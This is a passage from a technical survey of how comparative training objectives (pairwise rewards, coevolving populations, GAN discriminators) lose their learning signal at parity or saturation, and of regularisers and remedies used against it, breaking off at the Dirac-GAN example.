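# Comparative Training Objectives That Lose Their Signal, and the Regularisation Used Against It

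## Comparative objectives, Goodhart's law and regularisation

A comparative training objective improves a machine-learning model by scoring each output on how it compares with other outputs, not on an absolute scale. The other outputs may come from a human writer, an older copy of the model, or the model's other attempts at the same question. Developers use such objectives because it is often easier to judge which of two outputs is better than to give either one a score. But as a model improves, its outputs can become as good as those they are compared with, or start to win every time, and the comparison then gives little information about what to change next. Developers commonly respond with regularisation, which adds a term to the objective that favours some models over others on grounds separate from the comparison, such as closeness to the model's starting point.

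A student practises essays with a teacher who never gives marks. The teacher compares each new essay with another on the same title and records only which is better. In machine learning terms, the student is the *policy*, which is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each input (for a language model, each prompt). The recorded win or loss is the *reward*, a number attached to an output. The objective is the average reward over the outputs that the policy tends to produce, and its *gradient* is the list of its slopes with respect to each of the model's parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps along the gradient, so they stay the same where the gradient is zero.

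The teacher's verdicts vary from essay to essay partly because the essays differ in quality, and this part of the variation is the *signal*. The rest is judging error, such as favouring long words or skimming a page. An objective is *flat* if it barely changes as the policy changes. It is *degenerate* if it takes the same value for many or all policies, so that maximising it doesn't favour any of them over the others.

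### How a comparison loses its signal

A comparison is at *parity* when the compared outputs are equally good, or when the judge can no longer tell them apart. A common model of pairwise judgement puts an essay's chance of winning at σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead in quality. (In many training losses, d is instead the *margin*, the difference between the scores that the loss assigns to the preferred and the rejected output.) The slope of this curve is steepest at d = 0, where it equals 0.25, so a small real improvement raises the chance of winning most when the rival is equally good. At parity, however, none of the essays that the student is likely to write has a detectable lead over any other.

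A win rate of 50% therefore does not prove parity. A student who writes equal numbers of excellent and terrible essays also wins half the time, and can learn something from every verdict. The objective is strictly degenerate when a model competes against itself and both copies change together, because by symmetry the average win rate is then exactly one half for every policy. Freezing one copy as the rival restores the signal, as long as the outputs still differ.

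*Saturation* is the loss of signal that occurs when one side always wins. A student paired with a professional essayist, for example, can improve from hopeless to mediocre and still lose every round. Real differences in quality remain, but the win-probability curve has levelled off. At a lead of 5, the stronger side wins 99.3% of the time and the curve's slope is 0.007. At a lead of 10, the slope is about 0.00005.

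Some methods compare more than two outputs. The teacher might collect eight essays on one title, give each a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and compute each essay's *advantage*, which is its reward minus a baseline, here the average reward of the eight. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The rewards in such a *uniform group* (papers also write "zero-variance group") contribute nothing to the gradient, whatever the quality of the essays. The related property of the policy is its *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over the outputs it is likely to produce for one prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this variance equals half the average squared difference in reward between two independent outputs, so it measures how far the reward separates the policy's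 own attempts.

A flat objective does no harm when all of the policy's outputs already earn a high reward, but the gradient also vanishes when they all earn the same low reward. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the gradient for a single prompt is at most 6Lγσ^(2/3), where L is the output length, γ measures how strongly the model's internal scores respond to its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward for that prompt. The bound does not depend on the average reward. In three of the seven datasets in GRUE, a benchmark for training text generators by reinforcement learning, they found a considerable number of prompts with almost no spread in reward and a poor average reward. Reinforcement learning did little for those prompts. The Adam optimiser did not solve the problem, because it rescales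 the gradient of a whole batch and these prompts contributed a negligible share of that gradient compared with other prompts.

### Goodhart's law and its regressional form

Goodhart's law comes from monetary economics. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later rewording that Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, credits to Keith Hoskin. The blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses the standard example of school grades, which reflect understanding fairly well until pupils come under pressure to get good ones. Some pupils then learn for the test, and some cheat.

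Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into regions where the relationship no longer holds; in causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the relationship; in adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims exploits the proxy. *Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest and matters most here. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise.

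Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quantify the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If true quality X and error Z are independent and normally distributed, and the judge observes only their sum, then expected true quality rises by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) for each one-unit rise in the observed score, and the rest of the rise is error.

Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this problem, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, by Bayesian reasoning. The two claims are compatible. Someone who knows the two variances can shrink every observed score by the right factor and stop expecting too much. But if the factor is the same for every score, the order of the scores doesn't change, and neither does the choice based on them.

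A blog post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, goes further and denies that the regressional form is Goodhart's law at all. If tall basketball players are better on average, height is still as good a measure among the very tall as it was before, so the relationship has not collapsed. That seems a fair objection to the name. But the post concedes that a correlation usually drops when the range of the variables narrows. This concession matters more for comparative training, because the range of quality narrows as training approaches parity.

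Goodhart's law applies when optimisation continues after the real differences between outputs have shrunk and the remaining differences in their scores are mostly measurement error. A flat objective alone is not a case of the law, because a zero gradient exerts no optimisation pressure. An objective can also be flat when the measure is accurate. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved that a reward model (a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer) can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow, because it scores them too close together. In their account, ranking accuracy determines whether the objective slopes in the right direction, while reward variance determines how steep it is.

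Most of the technical papers describe the problem as "vanishing gradients", as Razin, Zhou and colleagues do, or as a degenerate objective, as Dymetman (2026) does in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rather than in terms of Goodhart's law. Linking these descriptions to Goodhart's law is an interpretation, and it holds only where some error remains for the optimiser to follow.

### An illustration with numbers

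The following invented figures show how quickly error comes to dominate the measured difference. Suppose that the true differences in quality between compared essays are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that the teacher's error is independent of them and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation e = 0.5. The formula from Gao and colleagues then gives an expected true gain of s²/(s² + e²) per unit of measured gain. The correlation between true and measured difference is s/√(s² + e²), and by a standard result for normal variables the teacher picks the better essay with probability 1/2 + arcsin(s/√(s² + e²))/π.

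| True spread s | Measured spread √(s² + e²) | True gain per unit of measured gain | Chance of picking the better essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 53% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the true differences shrink by a factor of twenty, while the measured spread shrinks by little more than half. Anyone who monitored only the scores would see an objective that is still far from flat, even though almost all of the remaining spread is error.

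Whether that does damage depends on the kind of error. If the teacher makes random, independent errors, they average out over many comparisons, so they slow the student's learning but don't bias it. A consistent preference for long words doesn't average out, because it favours the same essays each time, and a student who trains on the verdicts will drift towards long words. This drift is small compared with the student's real progress at s = 1, but it makes up most of the change at s = 0.2.

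The shape of the error distribution also matters. Gao and colleagues note that with normal error the true gain shrinks but never becomes a loss. They saw true quality rise and then fall in over-optimised reward models while the proxy score kept climbing, so the fall must have had some further cause. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the normal case "benign". Among outputs that score above some threshold, the correlation between score and goal goes to zero as the threshold rises, but the average of the goal keeps growing. Heavy-tailed errors, where a few outputs get wildly wrong scores, do much more harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and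 El-Mhamdi also constructed an example where large errors tend to go with low quality, and the average of the goal sinks towards its minimum as the threshold rises.

John Wentworth, commenting under the blog post on reinforcement learning, argued that approximation error is the wrong thing to worry about. If a proxy stays within ε of the true value everywhere, optimising it loses at most 2ε of true value, and the familiar disasters come from proxies that fail completely outside the region where someone checked them. This is partly reassuring at parity, where the essays are all about equally good. A student that optimises for the teacher's errors loses little quality while it keeps writing such essays, but it loses much more if it starts writing essays of a kind that the teacher badly misjudges.

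### What a regulariser adds

That is one argument for holding a model near a familiar starting point. A *reference policy* is a fixed or periodically updated copy of the model, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, from which the trained policy should not stray far. The *KL penalty* charges the policy for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that reference:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over outputs y sampled from π, of log π(y) − log π_ref(y).

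The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) writes the resulting objective as expected reward minus β times this divergence.

An *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y), and Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, writes the objective as expected reward plus λ times the entropy. With N possible outputs, H(π) equals log N minus the KL divergence of π from the uniform distribution, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference gives every output the same probability. A *gradient penalty*, common in adversarial training, applies to the discriminator (the network that tells real examples from generated ones)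 rather than the policy. It penalises the discriminator when its output changes steeply as its input changes.

The regularisers that act on the policy fit one general form,

J = S + βR,

where S is the comparative term, R the regulariser and β a positive weight. For the KL penalty R is minus the divergence, and for the entropy bonus R is the entropy. The gradient of J is the gradient of S plus β times the gradient of R. Where the gradient of S is zero, only βR is left, and R alone decides which way the policy moves. The weight β then sets the length of the step and has no influence on its direction.

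When every output earns the same reward, the regulariser alone determines the best policy. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert derives the policy that maximises expected reward under a KL penalty of weight β. It is proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β), the reference policy reweighted by the reward r. With equal rewards, the exponential factor cancels and the best policy is the reference itself. If an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty, the best policy is uniform, which for a language model means random strings of text.

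A toy case from Dymetman shows how R can distinguish between policies that earn the same reward. A base model has five possible answers. The three correct ones have probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the two wrong ones have 0.25 each. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so every policy that gives only correct answers scores a perfect 1, including the policy that always gives the first. The reward is therefore flat at the optimum, which does not reduce correctness but does nothing to preserve variety. The KL penalty does differ between these policies. Always giving the first answer has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.30, from the base model. Keeping the base model's proportions among the correct answers (0.20, 0.44 and 0.36) has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, the lowest of any fully correct policy. The penalty favours this policy only because it is closest to the base model,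 which does not show whether the second correct answer is better than the first.

There is also a respectable argument for the entropy bonus. Shen proved, for a simplified model, that the gradient of the expected reward is never larger than twice the policy's entropy, so a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one answer can hardly learn. But this is only an upper limit, so high entropy allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one. The bonus also raises the probability of bad outputs along with good ones. In Shen's synthetic test with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when fewer were. Razin and colleagues had already found in 2023 that entropy regularisation was inadequate against vanishing gradients, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes strong results with and without the bonus.

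A regulariser can always give a stalled policy a direction to move in, but it may not restore information about quality. A KL penalty adds information from outside the comparison, since the reference policy reflects what the model learned earlier. However, that information is about which outputs were likely, and likely outputs are not always good. An entropy bonus adds no information about the task, but it may help indirectly if a wider spread of attempts happens to include a better one and the comparison can still rank it higher.

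## 1990 to 2010: Coevolving populations that stopped testing each other

Computer scientists encountered this loss of signal in the 1990s, in programs that improved by simulated evolution instead of following a gradient. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, gives each one a score (its *fitness*), and copies the fitter ones into the next generation with small random changes, or *mutations*. *Competitive coevolution* uses two populations, usually called *hosts* (the candidate solutions) and *parasites* (the tests they face). An individual's fitness depends only on its results against members of the other population. Researchers hoped that this method would work without an absolute measure of quality and produce harder tests as the solutions improved.

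Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, applied coevolution to sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps two items in a list if they are in the wrong order. The shortest known network for lists of 16 items had 60 comparisons. Hillis first evolved populations of 65,536 networks against random samples of test lists, and the best result had 65 comparisons. The populations tended to settle on a mediocre design. Also, after a few generations almost every viable network passed most of the tests, so the tests "provided little information about differential fitness".

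Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists and scored a point for every list that its opposing network failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, the lists that exposed it multiplied. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Hillis wrote that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but published only the best network from each method, so the typical gain is unclear.

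Coevolution had replaced a fixed test, which became too easy, with one that evolved and could become too hard. It could also stall when populations cycled through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, or settled into a stalemate. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) gives the example of two populations of chess players that deliberately lose every game they play as black. Both win half their games, so neither is under pressure to improve.

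### Disengagement in the counting-ones game

*Disengagement* occurs when every member of one population beats every member of the other. All the winners then have the same top score and all the losers the same bottom score, so both sides are saturated at once. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) calls the same failure "detachment".

The standard illustration comes from *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001), which used "number games" designed to separate a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure. In the version known as counting ones, each individual is a string of bits, and the string with more ones wins. The researcher can tell exactly how good each string is by counting its ones, but the algorithm receives only the results of contests.

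*Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) used two populations of 25 strings. Each string had 100 bits, all starting at zero, and played five random opponents, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. Its fitness was its average score. To choose each parent, the algorithm picked two strings at random and copied the fitter one. Each bit of the copy then had a 0.5% chance of mutating, and a mutating bit became a 1 with probability β. A higher β for one population makes the game easier for that side, much as it is easier to write a list that a poor sorting network fails to sort than to design a good network.

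With β = 0.5 on both sides, the two populations in their example run pushed each other up to 100 ones. In a second run they set β to 0.25 for the hosts and 0.75 for the parasites. Both populations reached about 50 ones by generation 150, but then every parasite had more ones than every host, and from then on all hosts scored 0 and all parasites scored 1. A host with 50 ones was still better than a host with 45, but a tournament now chose between them at random.

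After that, only mutation moved the populations. A string with k ones gains 0.005 × (100β − k) ones per generation on average, so at first the hosts lost about 0.125 ones per generation and the parasites gained as many. The hosts drifted towards 25 ones and the parasites towards 75, so their counts had practically no chance of overlapping again.

Mutation continues without selection, so the hosts lost half of what they had gained, whereas a model trained by gradients would have stayed where it was. The mutation bias alone set the direction of change, as a regulariser would, and the parasites improved only because their bias happened to favour ones over zeros.

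Cartlidge explains that ordinary selection also pushes populations towards disengagement. Suppose that most parasites beat every host and a few still lose to some hosts. Only those few show which hosts are better, but they score lower than the unbeaten parasites, so they leave fewer offspring and disappear first.

An objective that goes flat because training succeeded may still cause problems later. Once all the sorting networks are perfect, every test list scores zero, so the lists start to drift. At first, networks that mutate and become faulty still fail some lists and die out. But if the lists drift towards easier ones, faulty networks can pass them, and errors can build up again.

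### Reduced virulence

Cartlidge and Bullock (2002), in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, proposed a remedy based on biology. A parasite that quickly disables its host may have less chance to spread, which is one reason the common cold is mild. Coevolutionary algorithms usually rewarded parasites for every win, but Cartlidge and Bullock gave the highest fitness to parasites whose hosts still won 25% of the time.

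Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, state the fitness formula as

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ².

Here x is a parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score in that generation, and λ is the *virulence*, a setting between 0.5 and 1. The formula equals 1 − (1 − x/λ)², so fitness peaks at x = λ and falls equally on both sides.

Suppose that the best parasite wins all its contests, so that x is simply the win rate, and set λ = 0.75. A parasite that wins 75% of its contests then has a fitness of 2 − 1 = 1. A parasite that wins 100% has 2.67 − 1.78 = 0.89. The same calculation for other values gives:

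| Virulence λ | Wins 50% | Wins 75% | Wins 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ranking) | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Tournament selection uses only the order of the scores, so the small size of the difference between 1.00 and 0.89 does not matter. At λ = 0.75, the parasite that wins three-quarters of its contests beats the one that wins all of them whenever the two meet in a tournament.

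This changes the parasites' objective from beating the hosts to remaining a useful test for them. If a parasite beats a share p of the hosts, the variance of the hosts' results against it is p(1 − p). That is 0 for an unbeatable parasite, 0.19 for one that wins 75% and 0.25 for one that wins half. (Developers face the same choice of difficulty when language models set tasks for other models.)

In one typical counting-ones run with a parasite bias of 0.75, Cartlidge and Bullock saw the populations disengage from generation 250 to 500. They repeated the run with the same random seed but lowered the virulence, λ, from 1 to 0.75 at generation 250, and the populations stayed engaged. Cartlidge later averaged 50 runs for each of many settings and found that lower virulence generally meant fewer disengaged generations, especially when the bias was large.

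The evidence from a practical problem is less direct. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved networks for sorting 13 items, with 30 runs per condition. Reduced virulence produced better networks in populations of 25, but the benefit shrank as the populations grew to 100. That fits the theory, because every member of a large population is less likely to beat every opponent. They still called the result suggestive rather than conclusive, because sorting networks are hard to analyse.

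Under reduced virulence, fitness no longer measures strength alone. At λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins all its contests and one that wins half of them both get a fitness of 0.89. Cartlidge measured the effect on performance by having a single population play counting ones against itself, so that one side could not get far ahead of the other. Over 30 runs for each setting, the population averaged 99.1% of the optimum at λ = 1, 94.8% at λ = 0.75 and 75.1% at λ = 0.5. So when there is no risk of losing the signal, reduced virulence only lowers performance. The loss may be smaller with two populations, where the hosts still get full credit for every win.

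The formula resembles a regularised objective, with a reward for winning minus a penalty on the square of the win rate, but its penalty depends only on the contest results. If every parasite wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and they all have the same fitness, whatever the value of λ. Unlike a KL penalty, it then gives no direction. Reduced virulence can therefore prevent the loss of signal but can't reverse it. Cartlidge confirmed this limitation by starting populations in a disengaged state and finding that the level of virulence made no difference to how long they took to re-engage.

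A more obvious approach is to reward parasites directly for spreading out the hosts' scores. According to *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014), Ashlock and colleagues tried this without success, because opponents that produce a wide spread of scores are typically not much of a challenge. Reduced virulence avoids this problem to some extent, since a researcher can keep λ close to 1. But Cartlidge and Bullock conceded that the best value changes during a run and that they had no way to adjust it automatically. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud, 2011) introduced a method for doing so, AVA, which lowers the virulence when a population's average score rises above a target and raises it when the score falls below.

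### Substitution of the fittest

AVA has settings of its own that need calibration. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge designed substitution of the fittest (SF) to have none. SF tracks δ, the gap between the average scores of the two populations, and intervenes whenever the gap has grown since the last generation. It first calculates a number of individuals to replace,

κ = n·δ^(1/δ), rounded up,

where n is the population size. With 25 individuals and a gap of 0.5, κ is 7. In the leading population, copies of the κ weakest individuals replace the κ strongest. In the trailing population, copies of the κ strongest replace the κ weakest. SF then subtracts δ from every score in the leading population and adds δ to every score in the trailing one, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.

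SF also has to be applied early. At δ = 1 the formula selects the whole population, so the substitution changes nothing, and shifting identical scores by the same amount leaves them identical.

They compared SF with AVA on the counting ones problem, running 50 trials for each pairing of biases. Each population's bias ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, and the parasites were never at a disadvantage. SF kept the populations engaged in every trial for 38 pairings, while AVA did so for only 12. Yet the two methods were about equally good at finding the solution, each producing a perfect host in all 50 trials for 18 pairings. When the biases were very unequal, such as 0.1 against 0.9, AVA got closer to the optimum.

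This is partly because the populations under AVA sometimes disengaged only after the hosts had reached 100 ones. The comparison was also a little unfair to AVA, which its designers had calibrated for biases of 0.5 and above and for runs of 750 generations, rather than the 1,000 it used. Hosts with a bias below 0.5 could not reach the optimum under either method. Engagement allows selection to act, but selection may still be too weak to overcome the mutations.

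Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022), in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest for health and well-being recommender systems*, repeated the test with 100 trials for each of 55 pairings and added reduced virulence with a fixed setting. The pattern was the same:

| Method | Pairings engaged in all trials | Pairings with a perfect host in all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced virulence | 11 | 18 |
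| AVA | 22 | 16 |
| SF | 35 | 17 |

They then tried the methods on a program that recommends meals and exercise. This time AVA kept the populations engaged more reliably, but SF found better recommendations. Populations of 260 or more hardly ever disengaged, even without a remedy. Both studies suggest that how long populations stay engaged is a poor guide to the quality of the final result.

One drawback of SF is that it deliberately discards the leading population's best individuals. In one run it removed the six fittest parasites at once, including one far fitter than the rest. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge warned that such sudden culls might themselves cause disengagement in more realistic problems.

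### Archives of past opponents

The other early remedy was to keep old opponents, an idea reused decades later to train language models against their earlier versions. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* credits the best-known version, the *hall of fame*, to Rosin and Belew. The algorithm stores the best member of each population in every generation, and later individuals play against a sample of these champions as well as current opponents.

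Archives of earlier opponents were mainly meant to stop populations from cycling through the same strategies, since a new strategy has to beat the old ones too. An archive can also help a population that has fallen behind. Hosts that all lose to the current parasites may still differ in how many earlier parasites they can beat, and selection can act on that difference. An archive helps the leading population less, because that population may beat all the old opponents as easily as the new ones.

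Cartlidge points out a serious drawback, which is that the archive keeps growing while the current population stays the same size. After 1,000 generations of counting ones, the archive would contain 1,000 champions from each side, compared with 25 current opponents. If the algorithm picked opponents at random from the two combined, only about 2% of contests would be against an opponent that was still evolving. The hosts would then face an almost fixed set of tests, which Hillis had introduced parasites to escape.

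Later archives were more selective. Olsson's design admits an individual only if it beats every current and archived opponent, then freezes its population until the opposing population produces an individual that beats it. The layered Pareto coevolutionary archive drops duplicates and individuals dominated by others. Even so, Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud found autonomous virulence adaptation (AVA) more efficient than this archive at evolving sorting networks and maze-navigation programs.

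## 2014 to 2025: Adversarial networks, from the perfect discriminator to gradient penalties

In the 2010s, disengagement reappeared in neural networks that compete while learning by gradient descent. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN). The policy in a GAN is a *generator*, which turns random numbers into outputs such as images of faces. A second network, the *discriminator*, receives either a real photograph or a generated image and outputs the probability that the image is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, who drive each other to improve until nobody can tell the forgeries from genuine notes.

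A GAN's generator never receives an absolute score for an image, because its reward comes from a discriminator that is also learning. GANs can therefore lose their signal through saturation, when the discriminator can always tell real images from generated ones, and they also have trouble at parity, when it can't tell them apart. Researchers later adapted training against a discriminator to language models, with human-written answers in place of photographs.

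### The optimal discriminator

Let p(x) be the probability density of the real data at a point x, q(x) the density of the generator's outputs, and D(x) the discriminator's output. Both networks train on the same quantity:

V = average of log D(x) over real data + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated data.

Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise V and updating the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step for each generator step.

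For a fixed generator, each point x contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V. The slope of this expression with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

D*(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).

If an image is three times as common among real images as among generated ones, the discriminator's best output is 0.75. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that Bayes' rule gives the same answer when a fair coin decides whether the image comes from the real data or the generator.

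Substituting D* into V shows what the generator minimises when its opponent is optimal. Let m = (p + q)/2 be the average of the two densities, so that p + q = 2m. Each of the two logarithms then contributes −log 2, and the rest is a pair of Kullback–Leibler divergences:

V* = −log 4 + KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p, q).

JSD is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the average of the two KL terms. It is zero only if p and q are the same distribution. The best possible generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the optimal discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere.

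### A divergence stuck at log 2

The divergence also has a maximum of log 2, about 0.69, which it reaches when the real and generated data do not overlap. In that case q = 0 wherever p is positive, so m = p/2 there and log(p/m) = log 2. The same holds on the generated data with p and q exchanged. V* is then 0.

In an example from Zhao, every real data point is the number 0 and the generator always outputs the number t. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 whether t is 100 or 0.001, and it drops to zero only at t = 0. The objective is flat everywhere except at the solution, so its value doesn't indicate how far t is from 0.

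Images have a similar problem. *From GAN to WGAN* (Weng, 2019) gives the example of a generator that makes 64 × 64 images from 100 random numbers. Those numbers determine all 4,096 pixels, so the generated images can fill only a thin surface (a *manifold*) in the space of possible images. Real photographs also occupy a small part of that space, because most combinations of pixels don't look like anything. Two thin surfaces in a large space may cross, but they will hardly ever coincide.

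Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that in this situation a perfect discriminator exists and the divergence is exactly log 2, however close together the surfaces are. This discriminator outputs 1 around almost every real image and 0 around almost every generated one, so it is flat at the generated images, where the generator needs a slope to learn from.

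A discriminator in training is only close to perfect, so they also proved a bound for that case. If its values and slopes are within ε of the perfect discriminator's, the size of the generator's gradient is less than

Mε/(1 − ε),

where M measures how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's parameters. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.11M, and at ε = 0.001 it is 0.001M. A better judge thus leaves the generator with a weaker signal.

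"Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" (2017) reports an experiment with DCGAN, an early GAN for images. Arjovsky and Bottou trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. The discriminator easily told real images from generated ones even when the generator had trained for 25 passes and produced images they considered remarkably good. The loss can therefore saturate when real and generated images are close in quality, as long as the discriminator can detect some difference between them.

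A discriminator may be able to tell real images from generated ones even if p and q are identical. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that a finite set of real images and a finite set of generated ones will almost certainly have no image in common. A large enough discriminator can memorise which images belong to which set. Its accuracy on those images is then perfect but does not measure the generator's progress.

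A discriminator trained only a little gave the generator inaccurate gradients, while one trained a lot gave it almost none. Developers compromised by taking only one discriminator step per generator step, which limited the stronger network much as reduced virulence had limited parasites in competitive coevolution.

### The non-saturating loss

Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that early in training the discriminator can reject poor images with high confidence, which makes log(1 − D) nearly flat. They suggested training the generator to maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D). This *non-saturating loss* has the same solution but a different slope.

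Let s be the discriminator's raw score, with D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The original generator loss uses log(1 − D), whose slope with respect to s is −D, while the non-saturating loss uses log D, whose slope is 1 − D. For a generated image with D = 0.001, the original loss multiplies the slope of the raw score by 0.001 in size, and the non-saturating loss multiplies it by 0.999. The two factors are equal in size at D = 0.5.

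Arjovsky and Bottou argued that this replaced a vanishing gradient with an unreliable one. The gradient of log D is the slope of D divided by D. Near a perfect discriminator both numbers are close to zero, so a small error in either can change the ratio greatly. They modelled these errors as independent random noise and proved that each component of the gradient then follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, which has infinite variance. They admitted that independence was too strong an assumption. In the DCGAN experiment, however, the gradients grew quickly and became noisier, and updates using them made the images worse.

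Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) replied in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that many criticisms of "standard" GANs applied only to the original loss, whereas most implementations used the non-saturating loss. They showed that the non-saturating loss's gradient does not vanish for two widely separated normal distributions, even when the discriminator is optimal.

Suppose the real and generated data are normally distributed with means 0 and 10, and both have standard deviation 1. The raw score of the optimal discriminator is log(p/q) = 50 − 10x, which has a slope of −10 everywhere. At x = 10, in the middle of the generated data, the score is −50 and the discriminator's output probability D is about 2 × 10⁻²². The original loss gives a gradient of about 2 × 10⁻²¹ there, and the non-saturating loss gives one of about 10.

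This is consistent with Arjovsky and Bottou's theorem, which concerns data that do not overlap at all or that lie on thin surfaces. Two normal distributions overlap everywhere, if only in their extreme tails, so the raw score keeps a slope.

Fedus and colleagues tested a case in which the real data lay on one line and the generator began on a parallel one, so the two distributions did not overlap. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is constant in this case, so minimising it directly would fail, but the non-saturating GAN moved its outputs onto the right line. They concluded that GAN training need not reduce a divergence at every step.

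This success is probably because a discriminator with limited training has not yet become flat on the generated data. Their other results fit that explanation. Non-saturating GANs did worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10, and a gradient penalty on the discriminator reduced this problem. The non-saturating loss corrects the factor that multiplies the score's slope, but the gradient is still zero if the slope is zero.

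### A distance that keeps its slope

Another remedy was to replace the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Weng explains it with piles of dirt. Suppose four piles in a row contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 shovelfuls, and they need to contain 1, 2, 4 and 3. The plan that needs the least work moves two shovelfuls from the first pile to the second, two from the second to the third, and one from the fourth to the third. Each move covers one place, so the total work, measured as shovelfuls times distance, is 5.

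For real data at 0 and generated data at t, the Wasserstein distance is |t|. It falls steadily as the generator approaches the data, whether or not the two overlap.

A Wasserstein GAN estimates this distance with a *critic*, which gives each image a score instead of a probability. By a standard theorem, the distance equals the largest possible gap between the average scores of the real and generated data, among all scoring functions whose slope never exceeds 1. When t is positive, f(x) = −x achieves this gap. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the generator receives an equally strong gradient at any distance.

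The limit on the slope preserves the signal. An ordinary discriminator can drop from 1 to 0 within the narrow space between the real and generated data and be flat on both. The critic can't change so abruptly, so to make the gap as large as possible, it has to slope all the way from one set of data to the other.

The first version crudely enforced the limit by clipping every weight in the critic to a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01. A later version, WGAN-GP, replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, which grows as the critic's slope moves away from 1 at points between real and generated images. Zhao cautions that the Wasserstein objective solves only the problem of non-overlapping data. It doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find the right critic, or that the generator will reproduce the full variety of the data.

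It also has a drawback at the solution, because the slope of |t| is 1 until the generator reaches the data and then abruptly changes sign.

### Circling at parity

When the generator matches the real data, the discriminator should be flat, because any slope there would push the generator away. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes zero slope on real data as the easiest way to make the generator stop, but the original objective does not reliably produce zero slope.

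Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, demonstrated this with the Dirac-GAN, in which each network has a single parameter. All the real data are at 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives x the score ψx. In their sign convention a higher score means "more likely fake". The objective is

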